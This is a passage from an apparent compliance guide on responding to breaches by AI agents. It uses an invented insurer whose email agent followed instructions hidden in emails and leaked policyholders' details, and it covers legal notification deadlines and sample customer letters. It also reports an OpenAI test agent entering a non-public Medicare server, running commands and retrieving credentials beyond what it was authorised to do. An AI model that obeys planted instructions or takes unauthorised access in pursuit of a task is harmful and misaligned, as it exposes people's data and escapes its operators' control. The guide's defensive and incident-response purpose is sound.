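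Attacks also tend to come in bursts. If 8 of the 9 replies went to the same sender on one afternoon, the logs would contain evidence of only two incidents, which is far too few to calculate a rate. An attacker who sent 200 successful emails in the first week would have caused 200 disclosures, and the later logs would contain no evidence of them.

If disclosures happened independently and at a steady rate, the 9 observed cases would give a 95% prediction range of about 1 to 11 cases for the unlogged period. Attackers do not behave that way, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

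Finally, the calculation does not identify the people affected, so the insurer cannot use it to decide whom to warn. Any exposed data could belong to any policyholder whose record the agent could reach. The insurer could use the figure of 4.5 as one scenario when deciding how many staff it needs to answer calls, but it should not tell a regulator or its customers that there were probably four or five more disclosures.

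### What to presume when logs are missing

The insurer still has to decide how to treat the 15 days without logs. It could presume that the agent exposed data unless evidence shows otherwise, or it could require evidence of exposure before treating anyone as affected.

European guidance leans towards the first approach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021) for consultation. According to the law firm Manatt's *EDPB's New Breach Guidelines Present Additional Challenges for Legal & Security Professionals*, a company with too few logs may have to assume in its risk assessment that someone accessed the data, even without forensic proof. Google similarly told organisations that had connected Drift to other platforms to consider their data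 compromised.

The best argument for this approach is that if missing logs counted in the insurer's favour, a company could avoid bad news by recording less. The insurer, not its customers, chose how long to keep the logs. Failing to warn customers is also a worse mistake than warning them unnecessarily, because an unnecessary warning causes worry and some wasted effort, but a customer who hears nothing cannot take precautions.

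Requiring evidence also has advantages. Many flaws are never exploited, and an organisation that always presumed exposure would send customers so many warnings that they might ignore one about a real exposure. A company may also have kept its logs only briefly to comply with data protection law.

This approach works well when the evidence is nearly complete. DataGuidance describes one of the Board's fictitious examples, in which ransomware encrypts data at a hospital. The hospital has logs of all data leaving its network, including outgoing email, and the Board presents the case as one without data theft. If logs that complete show no outgoing data, that is good evidence that none was stolen. The insurer no longer has its logs, so it cannot draw the same conclusion.

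If logs are missing for a period, the better default is therefore to presume that data was exposed, provided that the flaw was exploitable then and no other source rules out an attack. The strength of that presumption depends on the other evidence. The insurer has 9 confirmed disclosures, so it knows that the agent could leak data in practice, and it has no good reason to think the earlier days were safe. The presumption would be much weaker if the insurer had found no improper lookups in 12,000 conversations and daily totals showed nothing unusual in the first 15 days.

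A presumption should also affect some decisions more than others. Replacing a credential takes little effort, so the insurer should do it even if the credential only might have leaked. Writing to every policyholder takes more work and may frighten people, so the insurer should first consider how sensitive the data is and what customers could do to protect themselves. Whatever it decides, it should describe the 6,000 conversations as ones in which it cannot rule out exposure, and keep them separate from the 9 confirmed disclosures. It should also call its lawyers as soon as it confirms the first disclosure, because it may be legally aware of a breach long before it finishes the count.

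## Legal and contractual deadlines for notification

Some notification deadlines are so short that they expire before investigators know the full extent of the incident. One incident can also start several deadlines, because data protection, financial and product security laws have different triggers and recipients.

### Who has to tell whom

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is a controller, and the vendor that runs its agent is normally a processor. If the vendor discovers a personal data breach, it has to tell the insurer. The insurer then has to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In serious cases, the insurer also has to tell the policyholders.

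The chain may be longer, because the vendor often buys the model from another company. If the model provider takes two days to tell the vendor, and the vendor takes two days to tell the insurer, the insurer hears of the breach four days after the model provider did. According to the European Data Protection Board, the insurer's 72 hours begin only then. Its policyholders meanwhile go four more days without a warning.

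Besides the notifications in this chain, the insurer must report serious IT incidents to its financial supervisor, and the vendor may have to report to a cybersecurity authority and warn its users directly. A report by one company does not fulfil another's duty to report.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited

An unexploited flaw usually triggers no legal duty to notify anyone. The GDPR requires notification only after a breach, and the US laws require it only after an incident or a breach. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, a manufacturer must fix a flaw that nobody is exploiting but doesn't have to report it, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Manufacturers may report such flaws voluntarily, and financial firms may also choose to report a significant cyber threat to their supervisor.

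This explains why customers heard about EchoLeak so late. Microsoft knew of no attacks, so a law based on exploitation would not have required a report. Similarly, when an advisory arrives, the insurer has to investigate but has nothing to report until it finds signs that someone used the flaw. A contract can require earlier notice, though standard ones rarely do.

### The main regimes

The table gives the main duties. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and ENISA is its cybersecurity agency. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team. The three US states are examples, because every state has its own law.

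| Law | Who reports, and when the duty arises | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller: a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of awareness | Data protection authority | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, contact point, likely consequences, measures |
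| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor: any personal data breach | Without undue delay after awareness | Controller | No fixed list |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller: a breach likely to cause a high risk to people | Without undue delay | The people affected | Nature of the breach, contact point, likely consequences and measures, in plain language |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors: a significant incident | Warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | CSIRT or other national authority; service users where appropriate | First whether an attack is likely, then severity and impact, then cause and remedies |
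| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm: a major IT incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second | Financial supervisor; clients whose financial interests the incident affects | First the basic facts and the reasons for the classification, then impact and progress, then cause and costs |
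| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer: an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a remedy is available (vulnerability) or a month after the notification (incident) | CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform; affected users, with no fixed deadline | Product, nature of the flaw or incident, measures taken, and what users can do |
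| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed company: a cybersecurity incident that it judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public, through a filing | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| California | Business: someone without authority acquires certain kinds of personal information | 30 days from discovery | Residents; also the attorney general if the breach affects more than 500 | What happened, when, which information, and whom to contact |
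| New York | Similar | 30 days from discovery | Residents, the attorney general and other state agencies | Kinds of information, and whom to contact |
| Texas | Similar | 60 days from determining that a breach occurred; 30 days for the attorney general | Residents; also the attorney general if the breach affects at least 250 | For the attorney general: description, numbers and measures |

The early deadlines are workable because the first reports can be incomplete. The GDPR lets a controller supply information in phases, and a controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must explain the delay.

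NIS2 probably doesn't bind the insurer, because insurance is not among its listed sectors and DORA has its own reporting rules. It may bind the vendor, since cloud services are on the list. Under the Commission's thresholds for cloud providers, a suspected attack that compromises the confidentiality of customers' data is a significant incident, however few customers it affects. Details differ between countries because each one writes the directive into its own law. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a December 2026 newsletter for privacy professionals, that the Commission is consulting on common report templates.

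The US securities rule is more flexible about when its four-day deadline starts. The period begins when the company decides that the incident is material, although the company may not delay that decision unreasonably. Banking associations asked the regulator in 2025 to withdraw the rule, so a listed company should check the rule's current wording.

The state laws cover a narrower range of data than the GDPR. They typically apply to a name combined with data such as a social security number, a bank login or medical information. If the insurer had customers in Texas, a leak of only their names and home addresses would probably not trigger that state's law, but these are clearly personal data under the GDPR.

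### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from December 2027, but its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure came to light less than two weeks after those duties took effect. If the maker of the Zammad helpdesk sells the product in the EU, the company had 24 hours to send a warning once it was reasonably certain of the attack.

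The Act applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It also covers remote data processing, but only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, cloud services are covered only if they meet this definition. The recitals refer to NIS2 for cloud services in general.

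A pure cloud service is therefore outside the Act, but many agents are not purely cloud services.

| How the agent reaches customers | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The customer installs commercial agent software on its own computers | Yes |
| The customer installs the vendor's desktop or phone app, and the agent runs in the vendor's cloud | Yes, to the app and the cloud functions it depends on |
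| People use the agent only through a web browser | Generally no, though NIS2 may apply to the vendor |
| Volunteers publish the agent's code and make no money from it | Generally no; an organisation that supports the project may have limited duties |
| A company builds the agent for its own staff and supplies it to nobody else | No, because it has not placed a product on the market |

The second row covers the hardest cases. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Office programs that customers install, so an attack like EchoLeak could exploit a flaw in the cloud part of a covered product. Microsoft would probably have to report the attack even though it could fix the flaw on its own servers. If it offered the same assistant only on a website, the Act would probably not apply, though the attack might look the same to an employee whose mail was stolen.

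The insurer's own agent is a mixed case because the insurer installs the policy connector, a software product. If the connector's supplier markets it commercially, the supplier counts as a manufacturer. The supplier may not know of any attacks until the insurer tells it about the nine disclosures. That message could start the supplier's 24-hour notification period, so the insurer should include enough evidence for the supplier to assess the message.

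The insurer could also become a manufacturer. Hogan Lovells points out that "manufacturer" includes a company that has a product made and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. An insurer that gave policyholders a phone app under its own brand, with the agent inside, might therefore have to report attacks on the app.

Manufacturers report through a single platform, described in ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*. The report goes to the CSIRT in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and, normally at the same time, to ENISA. That CSIRT then passes it to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available, but may delay doing so in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's web page on the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*. The platform handles only reports under this Act, so a manufacturer that has also lost personal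 data must notify the data protection authority separately.

The duty to inform users is the most useful part for customers. A manufacturer must tell affected users about the exploited flaw or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may tell them instead. The lack of a deadline is a weakness, but some flexibility is useful because telling everyone about an unrepaired flaw may help attackers, while telling too few people leaves some customers exposed. Draft Commission guidance, as summarised by Hogan Lovells, recommends weighing these risks and does not require manufacturers to publish every technical detail. A manufacturer could at least tell customers immediately which function to switch off.

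### When an organisation is aware

Many of these deadlines depend on when an organisation became aware of the problem. The European Data Protection Board considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly to find out whether this happened. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's draft guidance uses the same standard for the Cyber Resilience Act. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the Commission has since published guidance on applying the Act.

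An unverified report may therefore not start the notification period, but an organisation can't wait for complete forensic proof. Clear evidence from outside can be enough to start it. If a policyholder forwards a reply that contains a stranger's policy details, the insurer is aware of the breach as soon as it receives that message, even if nobody in the security team has seen it.

A controller also cannot postpone awareness of a breach by declining to investigate. The GDPR requires appropriate security measures, and the European Data Protection Board expects these to include ways of detecting breaches and acting on them promptly. An insurer that received a security advisory on Tuesday but did not check its logs until the following Monday would struggle to defend the delay.

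The decision log is the best evidence of when awareness began. Hogan Lovells advises manufacturers to record when information arrived, what they knew at each stage, and why they did or did not treat the event as reportable. Such a record is equally useful under the GDPR.

### The insurer's data protection deadline

In the invented example, the advisory arrived on Tuesday at 09:00, and the team confirmed the nine disclosures on Wednesday at 15:00. Counted from that confirmation, the 72 hours end on Saturday at 15:00, because weekends count. EU rules on time limits exclude the hour in which the event happens, which might give the insurer until 16:00, but relying on the extra hour would be foolish.

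A regulator could argue that the notification period began earlier. The advisory is the weakest starting point, because on Tuesday morning the insurer knew only that its agent had a flaw. The date the vendor or the connector's supplier learned of the flaw is irrelevant, because neither had told the insurer about a breach of its data.

The first improper lookup is a much stronger candidate. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access, which could cover all 240 improper lookups. Suppose a staff member confirmed the first of these on Tuesday at 17:00 and saw that a stranger's email had caused it. The insurer could argue that, as far as anyone knew, no outsider had yet seen the record, and that some mismatches are legitimate. That defence is reasonable only until someone has checked the lookup by hand.

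One confirmed disclosure is already a breach, so the insurer's 72-hour notification period can start before its team has confirmed the others. If the team confirmed the first disclosure at 11:00 on Wednesday and the ninth at 15:00, the period began at 11:00 at the latest.

Saturday at 15:00 is therefore the latest deadline the insurer could defend, but it should not plan to file that late. It should count from the first confirmed improper lookup and file by Friday at 17:00. Filing earlier has very little downside, because the insurer can add to the report later. The first version can cover the nine disclosures, the 231 other improper lookups and the 6,000 unlogged conversations, and explain that the investigation continues.

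The insurer could avoid reporting only if the policyholders were unlikely to be at risk. That would be hard to argue if the recipient had deliberately tricked the agent into sending the data.

The insurer must also inform the policyholders if the risk to them is high, which depends on the people and the data. Details of cover may reveal an illness, and a leaked address could put some people in danger. The insurer can't easily tell which policyholders face these risks, so it should tell everyone whose data left the company. It need not wait until it has resolved the unlogged cases.

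The GDPR allows a public announcement in place of individual messages where contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. If the insurer later decides to warn every policyholder, it would have difficulty relying on that exception because it has their addresses.

### Whether DORA's thresholds are met

DORA requires the insurer to report only major incidents. Under the EU's classification rules, an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets either of two further conditions:

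- an attacker has gained successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems, and this may lead to data losses
- the incident passes at least two other thresholds, which concern clients and transactions, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost

"Critical services" includes financial services that need authorisation as well as systems that support important functions. A successful malicious intrusion also meets this part of the test by itself.

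The first condition is difficult to apply to prompt injection. The stranger used the agent to obtain records they had no right to see, so this was probably malicious and unauthorised access. If so, even nine disclosures make a major incident. However, a lawyer could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access to the system, because the stranger never logged in.

The second condition probably leads to the same result. The insurer would pass the 24-hour duration threshold if the disclosures spanned several days. Staff replies cost only €2,400 a day, but the insurer's estimate for a breach is €500,000 (both figures invented), which is above the €100,000 cost threshold. The insurer is far below the client threshold, which requires more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them. Duration and cost would be enough if the email service counts as critical, which seems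 likely for a service that answers questions about insurance policies.

The insurer should therefore classify the incident as major. Its first notice to the supervisor is due long before its GDPR report. The table is based on the insurer classifying the incident at 16:00 on Wednesday.

| Report | If awareness began on Wednesday at 15:00 | If awareness began on Tuesday at 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice under DORA | Wednesday, 20:00 | Wednesday, 17:00 |
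| GDPR report | Saturday, 15:00 | Friday, 17:00 |

In the right-hand column, the insurer has one hour from classification, because the 24-hour limit expires before the four-hour one. A firm that classifies an incident after the 24 hours have passed still has four hours from classification, but the supervisor may ask why classification took so long. The insurer should aim for 17:00 on Wednesday, which is feasible if someone has prepared the form.

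The second DORA report is due 72 hours after the first, so in this case the deadline is on Saturday. When a deadline falls on a weekend, DORA's rules let many firms, but not banks or certain other important firms, report by noon on the next working day. The GDPR has no such extension for its 72-hour deadline, so the privacy team may have to work on a Saturday when the colleagues who report to the financial supervisor do not.

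### What vendors promise in their contracts

The GDPR requires a processor to notify its customer "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of hours. The standard data processing terms of three large agent vendors are similarly vague.

| Vendor | Notice period | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Promptly and without undue delay after becoming aware | A breach of security that affects customer or personal data while Microsoft processes it |
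| Google Cloud | Promptly and without undue delay after becoming aware | A breach of Google's security that affects customer data on systems Google manages or controls |
| AWS | Without undue delay after becoming aware | A breach of AWS's security that affects customer data |

The definitions may matter more than the missing deadline. If hidden text in an email steers the insurer's agent, the vendor's servers may still be working as designed. Google or AWS could then argue that nobody breached its security, so it had no contractual duty to notify the customer. Microsoft's wording does not specify whose security has to fail, which gives the customer a better argument.

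None of these clauses requires notice of an unexploited flaw. Microsoft and AWS also make customers responsible for keeping their administrators' contact details current, so a notice sent to a former employee's address may count as delivered.

The insurer should ask for notice within 24 hours and a definition of "incident" that includes outsiders' misuse of the agent, even if nobody broke into the vendor's systems. DORA strengthens the insurer's position by requiring a financial firm's IT service contracts to oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set out the supplier's notice periods and reporting duties. A large vendor may still refuse to change its standard terms for one insurer, but it will probably have an addendum for financial customers.

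Contracts also create notification duties for the deploying organisation. A broker or corporate client may have negotiated notice within 24 or 48 hours, and a cyber insurance policy may require prompt notice as a condition of cover. The inventory should list these deadlines next to the statutory ones so that staff don't have to search through old contracts during a breach.

### The AI Act and CIRCIA

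The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not help the insurer's policyholders in December 2026. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them, generally within 15 days and sooner for the most serious ones. But a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster, postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems to December 2027. Until the rules that define high-risk systems apply, Article 73 covers practically nothing.

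The insurer's agent would probably fall outside it even then. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but this agent answers customers' emails.

A different duty already applies to the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This may cover a disaster involving the model behind the insurer's agent, but the company would report it to the AI Office, not to the insurer.

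The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 would require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. A company with US operations should confirm the rule's status before adding these deadlines to its plan.

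### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU governments want to relax the GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed its position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under that position, controllers would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text.

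Companies would also report through a national entry point that accepts reports under several laws. The Council prefers this arrangement, with an EU-level information point, to the Commission's proposal of a single entry point for the whole EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

None of this is law yet. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no existing obligation has changed. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects in February. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

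The argument for the higher threshold is that authorities receive many reports of minor breaches, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, and companies spend time writing them. The main drawback is that the company that caused a breach would decide alone whether the risk was high enough to report. A June draft of the position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes some safeguards. Companies would still have to document every breach and assess its risk, and the European Data Protection Board would draw up proposed lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk.

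If these rules already applied, the insurer's deadline would move from Saturday to Sunday at 15:00. If the insurer decided that the risk was not high, it could record the nine disclosures internally without reporting them to a data protection authority. It would still have to notify its financial supervisor, because the higher threshold applies only under the GDPR.

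## Writing and sending the notice to customers

The insurer can take most of the facts for its letters to policyholders from its report to the data protection authority, but policyholders want to know whether their own details are involved and what they should do now. The answers depend on what the investigation found about each person, so one letter for everyone won't work.

### Which customers need which notice

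Suppose the invented insurer's team has checked the nine replies that leaked data and found the details of nine different policyholders. It has also looked for other records of the 15 days without logs and found none. It then has four groups to write to.

| Group | What the insurer tells them | How |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 policyholders whose details left the company | Which details, when, and how to protect themselves | Phone call, then a letter |
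| The people whose records the agent opened in the 231 other improper lookups | That the agent opened their record, and that the team has found no sign that it sent anything | Letter |
| Everyone whose record the agent could reach during the 15 days without logs | That the insurer cannot tell whether anyone obtained their details, and why | Letter |
| Customers who only have to wait longer for a reply | What isn't working and what to use instead | Website and automatic acknowledgement |

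If every customer receives the same vague letter, those affected might think their details were only possibly at risk, and the rest might assume theirs were exposed too. In June 2026 an intruder got into the remote support platform of Medilink, whose customers hold patient records. Medilink's *Security Notification* was a general notice to all customers, and the company separately contacted those whose systems the intruder had accessed.

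The law may not require the insurer to write to the second group, because nobody outside the company seems to have seen their details. But the insurer knows who they are, and they would have good reason to be angry if they found out later.

Customers who only lose a feature need much less information. In April 2026 a fault at Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, disrupted medical software that depended on the agency. MediRecords' *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026) listed the functions users had lost, such as electronic prescribing and Medicare claims, named the supplier where the fault lay, and gave the time of each update. The same format works after a security shutdown, although this was an ordinary outage. The insurer should add a telephone number for urgent claims.

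### Notices from the vendor

The vendor's notice to the insurer should give the insurer's engineers what they need to act within hours: the affected versions, the dates when the flaw could be exploited, the function to switch off, the tokens to revoke, and the signs of an attack to look for in the logs. A policyholder can't use these details, and needs to be told instead that a stranger has her address.

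The vendor should normally let the insurer write to policyholders. The vendor doesn't know which policyholders face special risks, and most have never heard of the vendor, so its letter would look like a scam. It can help by giving the insurer a short, plain-language explanation of the flaw.

After the Salesloft Drift breach, many of the customers Cloudflare had to notify had security teams, so Cloudflare published the attackers' network addresses for those teams to search for in their own logs.

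### What to include

A notice to people whose data has leaked, or may have, should cover seven points:

- **What happened**, in two or three sentences.
- **When** it happened, and when the organisation found out.
- **Which data** someone obtained or could have obtained, item by item.
- **What the organisation has disabled**, and whether the danger is over.
- **What it doesn't know**, and whether it expects to find out.
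- **What the reader should do**, even if the answer is nothing.
- **When the next update will come**, and where to find it.

The instructions belong near the top because many people stop reading early. Cloudflare's notice takes about 12 minutes to read, but customers could learn from the first paragraph that they should replace any password or token they had shared in a support case. The contact point that EU law requires fits well next to the instructions.

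### Describing what the agent did

A notice that says "the AI made a mistake" or "went rogue" leaves out that the insurer chose the agent, connected it to every policyholder's record and let it send replies that nobody had checked. Readers may reasonably conclude that the company is avoiding responsibility. Such wording also leaves out the stranger who deliberately wrote instructions for the agent. "Hackers broke into our systems" would be misleading too, since nobody logged in.

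It is better to make the company the subject of the sentence about the harm and then explain the agent's part. For example, a notice could say, "We sent your address to a stranger. Our automatic reply system followed instructions that the stranger had hidden in an email." Cloudflare wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use", rather than blaming Salesloft.

The notice should describe uncertainty just as carefully. Suppose the insurer received the advisory on Tuesday 10 November and cut off the agent's access to policy records that morning. The 45-day exposure window then began on 26 September, but the tool-call logs only go back to 11 October.

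| Vague | Exact |
|---|---|
| "A small number of customers" | "Nine customers" |
| "We have no evidence that anyone accessed your data" | "We searched every reply we sent from 11 October to 10 November and found none with your details. We have no records from before that" |
| "Your data may have been affected" | "We cannot tell whether anyone obtained your address" |
| "Your data is now safe" | "The system has had no access to policy records since 10 November" |

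OpenAI used the phrase "no evidence" in its first notice about a breach of an Australian government website, and it soon had to give a different account.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. After having trouble finding the figure, the agent found a way into a non-public part of Medicare's statistics service, ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. This account comes from OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces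 at length.

The intrusion happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff checked that inbox once a day and started work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email.

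OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told one on 10 September, another on 18 September and the last on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced the Medicare breach.

OpenAI says it wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Kwon also said that OpenAI should use all the right channels so that several parts of a government know what is happening. The company now promises immediate notice followed by regular updates (Pearlman, *OpenAI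 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days or sooner.

The government's main complaint is the delay. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he considered its direct effects minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Albanese has also said that OpenAI has been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes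 for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

The government has the better argument. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. So for at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of a way to run commands on a government server without a password, while the agency that could close it did not know about it.

Waiting didn't make the notice accurate either. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September, it said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. The first notice gave the agency no reason to replace those credentials, though OpenAI may have corrected it privately before 28 September.

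The choice of channel caused further delay. OpenAI presented its email as a report of a "security vulnerability", though its own model had already exploited it. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites the public to report weaknesses but directs anyone reporting a cyber-attack to the Australian Signals Directorate. A phone call to Services Australia's 24-hour security operations centre would probably have saved a day and a half. The agency shares some of the blame because it checked the inbox only once a day, which is too slow for an inbox that may receive news of an intrusion. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that relays the Guardian's reporting.

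### Three notices compared

Services Australia was a victim of OpenAI's agent rather than an OpenAI customer, but it needed the same information a customer would. The table compares both OpenAI notices and Cloudflare's against the seven points. The assessment of the email is based on the passages quoted in Information Age.

| Point | Cloudflare, 2 September 2025 | OpenAI's email, 10 September 2026 | OpenAI's statement, 28 September 2026 |
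|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Attackers used a stolen credential to copy support cases | A model made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface | The same, with the task the model was working on |
| When | To the second | No date quoted | June; discovered in mid-August |
| Which data | Contact details and the text of cases, but no attachments | Parts of program files and settings, and a list of files | A separate list for each agency, now including credentials |
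| What the sender disabled | The Drift connector and all other outside connections to Salesforce | Nothing quoted | Some of its research models' network access |
| What is unknown | Where the attackers got one customer's token | "No evidence" of access to personal data or credentials | Whether one agency had meant its data to be accessible |
| What to do | Replace anything shared in a support case; download past cases to check | Accept a briefing and supporting evidence | Little for the public to do if the agent opened no personal records |
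| Next update | A technical article "in the weeks ahead" | None quoted | OpenAI promised regular updates at the October hearing |

Cloudflare's notice is the most useful, mainly because it gives customers a clear instruction despite uncertainty about what the support cases contained. Its main weakness is that it includes no date for the next update.

OpenAI's email was short, and its description of the flaw was specific enough for the agency to start looking. The later statement is much better on data and uncertainty, but its account of the agent's behaviour is only partly satisfactory. OpenAI wrote that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", which is accurate but makes the model the subject of the sentence. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had been running without the full safeguards, which readers need to know to judge the company's own part.

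Microsoft's "no action required" notices about Copilot would do badly on this list, because they can leave out both the dates and the data.

### Early notice or complete notice

OpenAI had some reason to want the facts first. An early notice can be wrong, and if a company has to retract a warning, customers may ignore the next one. If the insurer had written to every policyholder on Tuesday morning, it could have told them only that its agent had a flaw. Thousands of people might have phoned a support team that was already answering the agent's mail and could not have told them whether their details had leaked.

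The harm from a false alarm depends largely on who receives it. A security team deals with false alarms every week and can check the claim itself, but a policyholder can only worry. A vendor should therefore warn deploying organisations within hours, even if it knows little more than which function to switch off. The insurer should contact each of the nine as soon as it has confirmed that person's case. For the much larger group from the unlogged period, the insurer can reasonably spend about a week looking for other records. Waiting longer would probably leave people unprotected without giving the insurer anything new to tell them.

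An early notice can also help attackers if it explains a flaw that nobody has repaired. This is a good reason to leave out the technique, but rarely to withhold the notice. The vendor can tell customers to disable policy search without publishing the text that exploits it. The insurer's letters create little such danger, because the insurer has already cut off the agent's access and a researcher has published a demonstration. But other insurers may still be using the connector, so the letters should not name it or quote the malicious emails.

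The third risk is imitation. Once customers expect a letter about a breach, criminals can send a fake one that asks them to "confirm" their bank details. SBS reported that after the breach at MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription company, an official urged everyone to watch for scams, whether or not the breach had affected them. Cloudflare likewise warned that the attackers would probably use the stolen information for targeted attacks. Someone who knows a policyholder's address and exact cover could write a convincing fake.

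### Choosing the channel

Cloudflare notified customers by email and with a banner in its dashboard. The banner makes the notice harder to fake, because a customer who doubts the email can log in as usual and look for the same message. The insurer could put a similar banner on its customer website.

Email alone is a poor choice for the insurer. Criminals can easily copy an email, and customers may reply to the address the agent answered from. A letter takes a day or two longer but is harder to fake in large numbers. The nine should get a phone call first, because a leaked address may put someone in immediate danger. Fraudsters also use the phone, so the caller should not ask for personal information and should invite the customer to ring back on the number printed on their policy.

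Both letters should therefore contain no links or attachments, and the insurer should post the text of the general letter on its website before sending it. Support staff also need copies beforehand.

### The insurer's two notices

The first letter goes to each of the nine customers on Thursday 12 November, the day after the team confirmed the last case. The letters and their dates are invented, like the rest of the example.

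> **We sent your policy details to a stranger**
>
> Dear [name],
>
> On [date] we emailed your name, home address and details of your insurance cover to someone who had no right to see them. We are sorry.
>
> **If it could be dangerous for someone to know your address, please phone us now** on the number printed on your policy and ask for [name]. We answer this number day and night.
>
> The person wrote to our customer service address and hid instructions in the email. Our automatic reply system followed them and included your details in its answer. The answer contained nothing else about you. We do not know who the person is. We have found nine cases like this.
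>
> On 10 November we cut off the system's access to policy records. We confirmed your case on 11 November.
>
> Someone could use your details to pretend to be us. If anyone contacts you about your policy, end the conversation and phone us on the number printed on your policy. We will not ask for your password or bank details because of this incident.
>
> We are still checking an earlier period, from 26 September to 10 October. We will write to you again by 19 November, even if we have found nothing new.
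>
> [Name], data protection officer

The second letter goes out on 19 November to everyone whose record was in the policy system during the unlogged period, including the nine.

> **We cannot tell whether someone obtained your policy details**
>
> Dear [name],
>
> From 26 September to 10 October, a security flaw in our automatic email system could have let a stranger obtain your name, home address and details of your insurance cover. We do not know whether anyone did. We kept the records that could have shown this for only 30 days, which was too short. We are sorry.
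>
> We know that strangers obtained the details of nine customers between 11 October and 10 November. We have contacted all nine.
>
> On 10 November we cut off the system's access to policy records. Your insurance cover has not changed, and you do not need to change any password.
>
> Please be careful if someone contacts you and mentions your policy, even if they know a lot about it. End the conversation and phone us on the number printed on your policy. Please also phone that number if it could be dangerous for someone to know your address.
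>
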